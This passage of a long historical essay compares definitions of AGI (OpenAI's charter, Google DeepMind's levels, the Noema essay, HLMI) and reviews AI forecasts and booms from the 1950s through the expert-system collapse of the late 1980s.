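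| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A high score in one subject would not raise the overall grade on its own, because that grade depends on performance across most tasks.

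The name "Emerging AGI" also caused some confusion. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. But because they rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", anyone could truthfully report that Google DeepMind had classified it as a kind of AGI. They also placed other people's definitions on their grid. They put the Noema standard at Emerging and OpenAI's charter definition three levels higher, at Exceptional, so a system could be AGI by the first definition and still fall far short of the second.

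The grid is hard to apply because Morris and colleagues did not propose a test, and they left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They graded ChatGPT by their own estimate and described such placements as approximate. The grid still improved on a simple yes or no, because anyone who uses it to call a system AGI must state how many tasks the system can do and how well it does them.

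### Undefined terms and moving goalposts

The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went through the Noema essay line by line on their podcast. *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Bender and Hanna, 2023) criticized the essay for never defining general intelligence, only contrasting it with the narrow kind and appealing to the everyday meaning of the words. Bender and Hanna also objected that the question "why the reluctance to acknowledge AGI?" assumed that AGI existed, and that none of the four reasons offered for the reluctance was that the claim might be false. This last criticism is hard to answer, because people's motives for doubting a claim are not evidence that it is true.

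Bender and Hanna also denied that the long list of tasks showed much generality. They argued that answering questions, summarizing and telling stories are all the same task, in which the system continues a piece of text and a reader interprets the continuation as an answer, a summary or a story. In their view, people were mistaking their own ability to make sense of text for an ability of the machine.

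That may well explain some of the enthusiasm for ChatGPT's poems. It explains less about computer code, because whether code runs correctly doesn't depend on the reader's opinion. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had also limited their claim to tasks with measurable results and warned against confusing fluent language with intelligence.

Bender and Hanna had earlier argued, with the computer scientist Deb Raji and others, that no benchmark can measure ability at everything. On the podcast, Bender said that "you can't test the everything machine". She argued that people who make extraordinary claims have to prove them, and that critics have no duty to invent a better test.

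Morris and colleagues accepted that nobody can list every task a general system should do. They proposed a benchmark that testers would keep adding to. A system that passed the great majority of tasks, including new ones, would count as general for practical purposes. This seems reasonable, because we also judge people's general competence from a limited sample. But nobody had built such a benchmark in 2023, so Bender's point about the burden of proof still applied.

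Each side accused the other of moving the goalposts. The notes to Bender and Hanna's episode describe the Noema essay as a maze of "hype and moving goalposts". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig complained that critics kept devising new tests as models passed the old ones, and advised them to wait a few weeks before calling AI hype again.

The standard for AGI had become both harder and easier to meet, as Mitchell (2024) showed in *Science*. Some scholars once thought that beating people at chess, translating languages or holding a conversation would take general intelligence. They turned out to be wrong, so passing those tests no longer counted for much. AI researchers also found that laundry and plumbing were much harder for machines than chess, and narrowed the definition of AGI to "cognitive tasks". Dropping a test can be an honest response to learning that it was a bad one, but it is evasive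 when someone does it only after seeing the result and will not say in advance what would count instead.

Neither side had softened much by 2025. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) called AGI a vague term that helps technology companies attract money and avoid accountability. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) announced a debate between Bender and Bubeck, who had since moved to OpenAI, on whether chatbots really understand anything.

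### Who decides what counts as intelligence?

Mitchell's main complaint was that governments and large companies were making important decisions based on a term whose meaning researchers still disputed. She also argued that the dispute went beyond wording. AI researchers often describe intelligence as the ability to reach goals or maximize a reward. Under that definition, intelligence looks like a quantity that a machine could keep increasing, and some researchers expect AGI to improve its own software until it far surpasses people.

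According to Mitchell, most people who study human and animal minds disagree. They see intelligence as a complex mix of general and specialized abilities, and in people it also depends on having a body, emotions and other people to learn from. On this view, a machine with human-level abilities might be no better at redesigning itself than people are at re-engineering their own brains. Someone who holds this view would expect a different future after AGI, even if everyone agreed on when it had arrived.

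In *Unsocial Intelligence*, a paper for a 2024 conference on AI and ethics, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argued that no definition of AGI can be neutral. They called intelligence a "thick" concept, a philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To define it, someone must decide which abilities are worth having. The definition in OpenAI's charter gives priority to paid work, which implies that other work matters less. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, which implies that arithmetic and factual accuracy, both weak points of the models, are less important, but they never explained why.

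Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticized Google DeepMind's grid for excluding physical tasks, which they found mysterious because physical tasks are no harder to measure than mental ones. Morris and colleagues had justified the exclusion by saying that most definitions leave such tasks out and that machines lag behind in them. But these are reasons of convenience, and leaving out what machines do badly makes AGI easier to reach. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubted that a single scale could serve every purpose, because the best scale for measuring progress might not be the best for assessing danger.

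They concluded that the people affected by the technology should have a say in what it is for, for example through citizens' assemblies. They make a strong case that choosing a standard involves values, but they do not claim that this makes the measurements matters of opinion, and it doesn't. Doctors need values to decide what good health is, but not to measure a patient's blood pressure. Similarly, a citizens' assembly could reasonably decide which tasks an AI ought to be good at, but only a test could show whether GPT-4 was good at them.

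### GPT-4 by four standards

Applying several definitions to one system shows how much the choice of definition matters. The table judges GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

| Standard | What it requires | Verdict on GPT-4 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | Not AGI | It could not plan well or work for long without a person directing it |
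| Google DeepMind's grid | For "Competent AGI", at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | "Emerging AGI" | It was good at essays and simple code, but weaker at mathematics and facts |
| The Noema essay | Competence at almost any measurable information task that people can put into words | AGI, according to the essay | It could attempt nearly all such tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Better and cheaper than human workers at every task, unaided | Not HLMI | People still did many tasks better |

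GPT-4 was clearly not AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, though it did very well on some tests of professional skill. When Bubeck's team gave it practice questions for software jobs at Amazon, it scored higher than every human user of the website that hosted them. Bubeck warned that this did not mean Amazon could hire it. Interviewers do not check whether candidates will remember today's work tomorrow, because people normally do, but GPT-4 did not. Even if "economically valuable work" meant only office work, GPT-4 would not meet the charter's definition, because the charter also requires high autonomy, which GPT-4 lacked.

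Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rated autonomy separately from its AGI grades, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. It noted that people might choose to use even a very capable system as a tool, so a future system could be "Competent AGI" while doing nothing without instructions. GPT-4's weakness on the grid was its uneven performance.

The Noema verdict depends on what "competently" means, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not specify. GPT-4 arguably passed if it means giving a useful answer most of the time, but failed at a large share of tasks if it means doing as well as a typical skilled adult, as in Google DeepMind's grid. Some of GPT-4's failures looked absurd, such as mistakes in simple addition from a model that could solve Olympiad mathematics problems. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that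 such errors do not by themselves rule out general intelligence, because a machine's abilities need not have the same pattern as a person's. By the same reasoning, an excellent score on one kind of test cannot establish general intelligence.

HLMI is the easiest case to judge, because a single task that people did better would rule GPT-4 out, and GPT-4 could not do laundry.

The same person could consistently say that GPT-4 was AGI by the Noema standard and "Emerging AGI" on the grid, but neither AGI by the charter nor HLMI. In practice, people left out which definition they were using and said "AGI is here" or "AGI is nowhere near", as if they were contradicting each other. Better systems have not ended the argument. In 2026 scholars were still announcing that AGI had arrived, including four at the University of California, San Diego, as Erika Johnson reports.

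### What they disagreed about in fact

Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not have settled everything, because people also disagreed about the facts, including how much GPT-4 was reasoning about new problems and how much it was recalling its training data. Bubeck thought the unicorn and the other invented questions ruled out simple copying. Marcus thought nobody could know without seeing the data. Researchers with access could have investigated this, but OpenAI kept the data secret.

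People also disagreed about how well GPT-4 performed across the full range of human tasks. Everyone accepted that it could do impressive things and make foolish mistakes, but nobody had measured how often it did each on a broad sample of real work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called such models competent at almost any information task, while Morris and colleagues rated them below competent on most tasks. Tests could measure this performance, although part of the disagreement comes from what each group meant by "competent".

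The most important question was whether the flaws would disappear as models improved. In March 2023, Bubeck said nobody knew whether researchers could eventually fix hallucination, the tendency to make things up, or whether it was a "fatal error" in language models. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected newer and larger models to keep passing tests that current ones failed. Marcus thought a reliable system would need symbols and rules alongside neural networks. People who said AGI was near were mostly predicting that the flaws were temporary. That prediction could be checked against later models, whether or not anyone called them AGI.

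## What did AI researchers promise from the 1950s to the 1980s?

The field of AI took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and some of its leading researchers were soon making predictions with dates. People who doubt new claims about AGI often quote these predictions. The quotations usually circulate without context, and the most extreme one is probably false.

### Simon's ten-year predictions

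In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist and AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, told a meeting of operations researchers that computers were about to transform their work. Operations researchers use mathematics to plan things such as production schedules. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints extracts from the talk, which Simon wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon and Newell argued that the field had succeeded only with "well-structured" problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by computation. Most of an executive's decisions are not like that. Drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is a matter of finding the right words rather than calculating an answer.

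Simon believed that computers could now tackle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but do not guarantee an answer. His main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw to find proofs in formal logic. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018), it soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Simon also mentioned programs that played checkers and composed music. He warned his listeners that there were still very few such programs and that his claims were very strong.

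He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

None of this had clearly happened by 1967. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late, and AI systems took decades longer to prove important new theorems. Psychologists still state most of their theories in words. The prediction about music is harder to assess, because Simon did not specify how many critics had to agree, and "a competent judge" had already told him that one computer's compositions were interesting.

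Simon set no deadline for his most sweeping claim in the talk. He said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle every kind of problem the human mind had taken on. For the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of many early predictions. He found it unclear what Simon meant, but taken together with the ten-year predictions, it sounded to him as if Simon expected highly general AI within a few decades.

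### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known prediction comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the next sentence, he wrote that people would still operate earth-moving equipment, solve some unusual problems and serve customers face to face. But people often quote his prediction as a forecast that machines would replace all workers by 1980.

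He was relying on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. Suppose a machine can check invoices forty times as fast as a person and load trucks twice as fast. If machines are scarce, a firm does best to have the machine check invoices and the person load trucks. By this reasoning, people would keep working even if machines could do everything.

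In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, the economist Langlois (2002) judged that the essay's predictions about how people and machines would divide work had held up "remarkably well". Muehlhauser used the same passage to argue that Simon may not have been predicting HLMI. Muehlhauser was right by the usual definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, because Simon thought people would remain the better choice for some tasks.

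But comparative advantage limits only what employers will choose to automate, not what machines can do. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, quotes more of Simon's writing from 1960, in which he predicted that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He also expected computers to match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within a decade. The popular version leaves out Simon's sensible view of employment, but it gets his technical prediction right, and that prediction failed.

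### Good and Minsky

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, was unusual in giving a margin of error for his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a range of about 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if someone built such a brain within the next century, which he thought likely.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that the hard part was to build a machine with "the latent intelligence of a small lizard", because evolution took billions of years to produce a baby and only a million of those years went into human beings. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more again. People could teach such a machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one, which would set off an "explosive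 development in science". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Good admitted that he might be wrong. In that case, he wrote, people would have to be content with machines that were "fantastically useful for information retrieval", translated languages, and wrote poetry at great speed but without much inspiration. This describes the chatbots of 2023 fairly well. But Good thought it more likely than not that machines would have no such limit.

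According to Muehlhauser, Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would probably arrive before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 24 years away. In 1959 he had predicted a useful artificial brain in 20 years. The ultraintelligent machine was a harder target, but he still seems to have had poor evidence about how far away such machines were.

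Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, was vaguer. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". They had not done so when he died in 2016, but because he wrote "may", as Gubrud did, the prediction can't be scored as right or wrong. In 1967 he was more definite, saying he was convinced that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is about thirty years, he was wrong, since the machines of 1997 could play chess but could not hold a conversation or understand a story.

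Part of this optimism came from some early researchers' belief that great chess players used the same principles as people doing anything else that takes intelligence. They concluded that a program that mastered chess would have found those principles. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck later remarked that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

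### The perceptron in the press

Simon and Minsky worked mostly on programs that followed explicit rules. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, instead designed the perceptron, a network of simulated nerve cells that learned to sort pictures into classes by adjusting its connections. It was a simple forerunner of the neural networks behind current AI.

In 1958, after a demonstration arranged by the US Navy, which funded the work, the New York Times called the perceptron the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives this as an early example of the field's overconfidence.

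Rosenblatt's own proposal from January 1957 was also ambitious, but more careful. Chauvet quotes him as expecting such devices "ultimately" to form concepts, translate languages and solve problems by inductive reasoning. He promised only that the pilot model would learn to respond to ordinary visual patterns. Machines that build on his idea now do most of what he listed, though it took more than half a century. The passages Chauvet quotes don't mention reproduction or consciousness, so those claims, the most startling in the story, came from the Navy or the newspaper.

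### The disputed quotation in Life

In November 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "three to eight years", which meant by 1978 at the latest. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach genius level. If Minsky made this forecast, it was one of the most embarrassing in the field's history.

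Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and the evidence Muehlhauser collected mostly supports him. McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. The article describes Shakey rolling down a hallway and looking into offices, but Raphael said that Darrach never saw the robot work because the team was switching computers during his visit.

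The article misspells the robot's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to another historian, Daniel Crevier, the robot could barely navigate a straight corridor.

Minsky may have made the remark, since he had an obvious reason to disown it and it resembles the optimism he had expressed in 1967. He later said that his real view in 1970 had been John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal, and the earliest record he found of Minsky citing the joke dates from 1981. Even so, the quotation should not count as Minsky's prediction, because he denied it at once and the article is so unreliable. It does show what readers of a mass-market magazine were told about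 AI in 1970.

### The doubters

Many people at the time were unconvinced. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", told John Pierce of Bell Labs that his cautious view of computers was "almost completely false". Minsky said that he doubted it, but that an IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Pierce replied that these were nice bets and asked, "Will I live so long?" A 2015 smartphone is nearly three million times as fast as the IBM 704.

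Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel. He thought that computers worked very differently from brains, and that pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer in which no component had a simple job that anyone could describe. Modern neural networks fit that description well. In 1963 he wrote that if machines ever outsmarted people, it would be "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser concluded that Shannon's expectations in the early 1960s look reasonable in hindsight.

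Shannon was sometimes optimistic, though. Mitchell quotes him as saying in 1961 that he "confidently" expected laboratories to produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. He may have meant a machine that could move about and perform tasks rather than one that matched human intelligence, but the deadline passed without even that.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most detailed critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He described a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in AI research on translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving. He argued that people pick out what matters, use the context, and notice things at the edge of awareness without examining each one, whereas the programs worked through lists of possibilities.

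Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak, because Dreyfus was trained in a branch of philosophy far from computing. After reading it, he judged the critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly replied to it, and they often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus made this easier by writing carelessly, since he would say that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the kinds of programs people wrote then. His argument holds up well against the AI of the 1960s, but it did not prove that computers could not do the things he called impossible.

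Muehlhauser admitted that good critics are easier to recognize fifty years later than at the time. He guessed that he might have believed Simon and Minsky after fewer than 15 hours studying the subject, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

### The 1972 survey

Most AI researchers never published a date, and those who did may have been the most optimistic. The first known survey of the field's opinions helps correct for this. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence were asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the results. Donald Michie led the main British AI laboratory, at the University of Edinburgh, but it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*.

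| Expected arrival of adult human-level AI | Share of respondents | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The first group was wrong, and the second was also wrong by any demanding definition of human-level AI. But the largest group chose the latest option, and human-level AI did not arrive early enough to prove them wrong. The researchers also split roughly equally on whether an AI takeover was a negligible or a substantial risk, and few thought it an overwhelming one.

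The survey offered only a handful of options, so someone who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50. It did not ask how confident people were, and almost nothing is known about how the 67 respondents were chosen. Despite these weaknesses, AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* rightly points out that the median answer, 50 years, is no more optimistic than the answers researchers were giving some forty years later. The few famous forecasts of the 1960s were therefore a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed, at least by 1972.

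Other documents from these years also suggest caution. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from human thought. In June 1972 ten leading researchers and industry figures met on Lake Como to discuss the threats that human-level machines might pose, and concluded that it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* calls that excuse disingenuous and attributes it partly to fears about funding.

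### Why success on small problems did not last

Early AI programs mostly worked by search. A program listed the steps it could take, then the steps it could take after each of those, and so on until it reached its goal. This worked well on small problems, but the number of possibilities grows extremely fast as problems get longer. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion.

Suppose a program has ten choices at every step and can check a thousand sequences of steps per second. The table shows how long it would take to check every sequence.

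| Steps to the solution | Possible sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes |
| 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 12 days |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 32 years |

The problem that takes 32 years has only four times as many steps as the one that takes a second. Faster hardware doesn't help much, because a computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further in the same time. Researchers who expected a successful demonstration to scale up as computers improved were therefore likely to be disappointed.

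A good heuristic helps much more. If a rule of thumb could discard seven of the ten choices at each step, the 12-step problem would have about 531,000 sequences, which the program could check in nine minutes. This is why Simon put so much faith in heuristics. But a rule that discards bad moves in chess is useless for translating Russian, and nobody found a rule that worked for everything. In the early 1970s, computer scientists developed ways to classify how hard problems are. According to Haigh, AI researchers who applied them found that many of their central problems were NP-complete or harder. For an NP-complete problem, nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case.

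Some researchers avoided the explosion by working with tiny artificial worlds. The best-known of their programs was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis. A user could type English instructions to move blocks around on a simulated table, or ask questions such as whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing that supported it. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the program's famous dialogue and that it was never reliable even in its small world.

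Even in a world made only of blocks, the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. Three different blocks can stand on a table, alone or in stacks, in 13 ways, counting only which blocks sit on which. Ten blocks can be arranged in nearly 59 million ways. An ordinary kitchen contains hundreds of objects, some of which can also break, spill or belong to someone.

Language was also difficult because a program cannot parse many sentences without knowing about the world they describe. Researchers had expected to need powerful reasoning and a few facts, but found in the 1970s that ordinary tasks need enormous amounts of background knowledge.

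In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, could not compute some basic functions, such as "exclusive or", which outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can compute it, but funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing.

### The reports of 1966 and 1973

Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. The US government had supported the field generously, and the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a committee of scientists to review its progress. In 1966 the committee reported that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". Government funding ended soon afterward. The committee's verdict on existing programs was fair, and Shannon had pointed to the cause of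 their poor results three years earlier, when he wrote that first-rate translation would need at least a primitive notion of meaning.

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. According to Haigh, the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but he objected to the field that claimed to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The council published his survey as a "paper symposium", with replies from four scientists, including Michie (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, in *Lighthill Report*). The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

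Lighthill's sponsor wanted the conclusion he reached, which is a reason to read him skeptically, but he had found a real weakness in how AI researchers presented their work. They often described a program that did one narrow thing as a step toward general intelligence, usually without evidence for the connection.

### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Many accounts describe what followed as the first "AI winter", a period when disappointment cuts funding for and interest in AI. Mitchell, who counts two winters, says the optimism of the 1960s led to excessive promises. In her account, the Lighthill report and a similarly negative study for the US Department of Defense then caused sharp cuts in Britain and the United States. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) gives a similar account and combines sixteen published illustrations of AI's "summers" and "winters"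 into a single curve. The curve shows what the people who drew the illustrations believe, but many of them may have copied the same story from each other.

Haigh argues that this first winter did not happen. He looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. It had 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, supposedly the depths of the winter, it had 3,500. The whole association grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, so the growth of computing does not explain the rise. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the 1970s.

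Haigh thinks the story of an AI winter came from the researchers who suffered most from funding cuts. A few laboratories, chiefly at MIT and Stanford, had received large sums from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, with few conditions. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from paying for research with no direct military use. Congress was worried about the Pentagon's influence over universities after Vietnam, so at least some of the cuts had little to do with broken promises about AI. The researchers at these laboratories felt the cuts, and they later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

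His figures are good evidence that interest in AI grew, but weaker evidence about funding, because joining a special interest group takes little money. Funding for machine translation, neural networks and British AI did collapse, but the 1970s were not a winter if the term requires a decline in both funding and interest across the whole field. Nils Nilsson, another historian of the field, dates its "boomtimes" from 1975.

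By the mid-1970s, however, most researchers had realized how hard human-level AI would be and had become wary of giving dates. McCarthy said in 1977 that success would require "conceptual breakthroughs" and might take anywhere from 5 to 500 years. The turn to special-purpose programs that Wang describes also happened at this time.

### How expert systems worked

The most successful of these programs were expert systems, which imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who taught at Stanford, built some of the first, including one that suggested the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data and another that diagnosed blood infections. He tried to avoid the combinatorial explosion by giving a program a specialist's rules, so that it, like the specialist, would rarely have to consider every possibility.

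An expert system has two main parts. The first is a list of rules of the form "if this is true, then do that". The second is an inference engine, a general program that compares the rules with the facts of a case, applies those that fit, adds the results to the facts, and repeats. To write the rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, ran test cases, traced the chain of rules that had led to each mistake, and went back to the experts to correct it. Because the rules were separate from the engine, a company could in principle reuse the engine in another field by writing new rules.

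The standard example was R1, also known as XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers as collections of parts, and somebody had to check that the parts were compatible and decide how to assemble them. The first version did this with 480 rules. To simplify, one rule might add a controller if an order included a disk drive without one, and another might add a second cabinet if the first had no room for the controller. An order for a disk drive could therefore lead to an extra cabinet, although no single rule connected the two.

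R1 shortened delivery times by months, and DEC estimated that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Other companies wanted similar results, and by 1988 DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, the whole AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

### Japan's project and the response to it

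Government money added to the boom. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers" that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States, warning that Japan could overtake American computing as it had American television and motorcycle manufacturing. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program" for expert systems.

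American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the initiative assumed existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. The test case was a self-driving military vehicle. The program's planners were repeating the mistake of the 1960s, since faster computers don't solve problems whose computing demands grow faster than computers improve.

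### "AI winter" as a warning

Researchers who remembered the 1960s were nervous. In 1982 Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune that he feared "romantic expectations" would lead to another disappointment. Two years later the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at its annual meeting. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced it by describing a "deep unease" among older researchers that expectations were too high.

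He asked the audience to imagine a worst case in which, within five years, the military's autonomous vehicles failed to drive, Japan's project led nowhere, every start-up failed, and funding for anything connected with AI dried up. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people, he said, called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists then feared a nuclear war would cause. He called the scenario unlikely but raised it because he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

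Most of it happened. DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and the specialized expert-system industry soon collapsed. Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, remembers being advised not to put "artificial intelligence" on her job applications. Researchers continued their work under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the 1980s peak.

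Expert systems failed for two main reasons. First, they were brittle and often broke down in situations their rules did not cover. Experts rely on a great deal of common sense that they never think to mention in an interview, so nobody wrote it into the rules. Second, the systems were expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to look after its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. Haigh observes that a company that bought software to replace its experts had to hire new experts to run it. He compares expert systems with relational databases, another ambitious idea that moved from universities to start-ups at about the same time. Relational databases became a standard part of business software, which suggests that hype and a general slump in computing do not fully explain why expert systems failed.

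### What the 1980s actually promised

Muehlhauser concluded that the 1980s AI boom was mainly about useful, narrow products, and that few people were promising human-level AI in the medium term. He found only three forecasts of anything like human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, none closely connected with expert systems. Even the enthusiastic press was restrained about human-level AI. A 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough toward genuine intelligence, but went on to describe how hard it was to make simple programs work.

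Muehlhauser's count missed Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which also forecast human-level AI, but with dates from about 2022 to 2076. Those dates support Muehlhauser's conclusion. Solomonoff counted the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as the first milestone toward human-level AI. He estimated that the next, a general theory of problem solving, might take anywhere from one to fifty years.

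Some projects were broader. In the 1980s the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated this would take about 2,000 person-years. Mitchell describes the American and Japanese government programs as aiming at ambitious or general AI, and a computer that converses in ordinary language would have needed more than 480 rules. But Cyc was an exception, and the companies buying expert systems wanted to process orders and diagnose faults. Muehlhauser's conclusion holds for the commercial boom but less well for the government programs.

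His other conclusion, that retellings often exaggerate the best-known early hype, is right about the Life quotation and partly right about Simon's 1960 essay. But Simon's talk of 1957, Good's guess of 1978 and Minsky's promise of 1967 are as bold in the original as in the retelling. Muehlhauser himself considered the years from 1956 to 1973 the peak of AI hype.

The difference between the two periods matters for Mitchell's account of repeating cycles. In the 1960s several leading researchers promised general intelligence and were wrong. In the 1980s companies mostly promised specialized software, some of which worked, but the industry still collapsed. People were too optimistic in both periods, but only the first provides evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. Chauvet also finds a regular pattern, with success and then criticism returning about every 30 years, but he bases it on only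 three rounds, in 1958, 1988 and 2018. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, the field had been through only one full AI winter when Mitchell wrote, which is too few to show that winters come in cycles.

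## What was promised between 1990 and 2022?

After the expert-system companies collapsed, few AI researchers wanted to put a date on human-level AI. Most of the bold forecasts of the 1990s came from futurists who followed computer hardware, which had improved quickly and steadily for decades. These futurists shared ideas and sources, so their similar dates are weaker evidence than independent forecasts would be. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one widely used collection came from just three groups, one of which was this "tight-knit" circle.

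After 2012, prominent people often predicted that deep learning would soon take over particular jobs. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had begun to beat other methods at recognizing images and speech.

### Moravec's arithmetic

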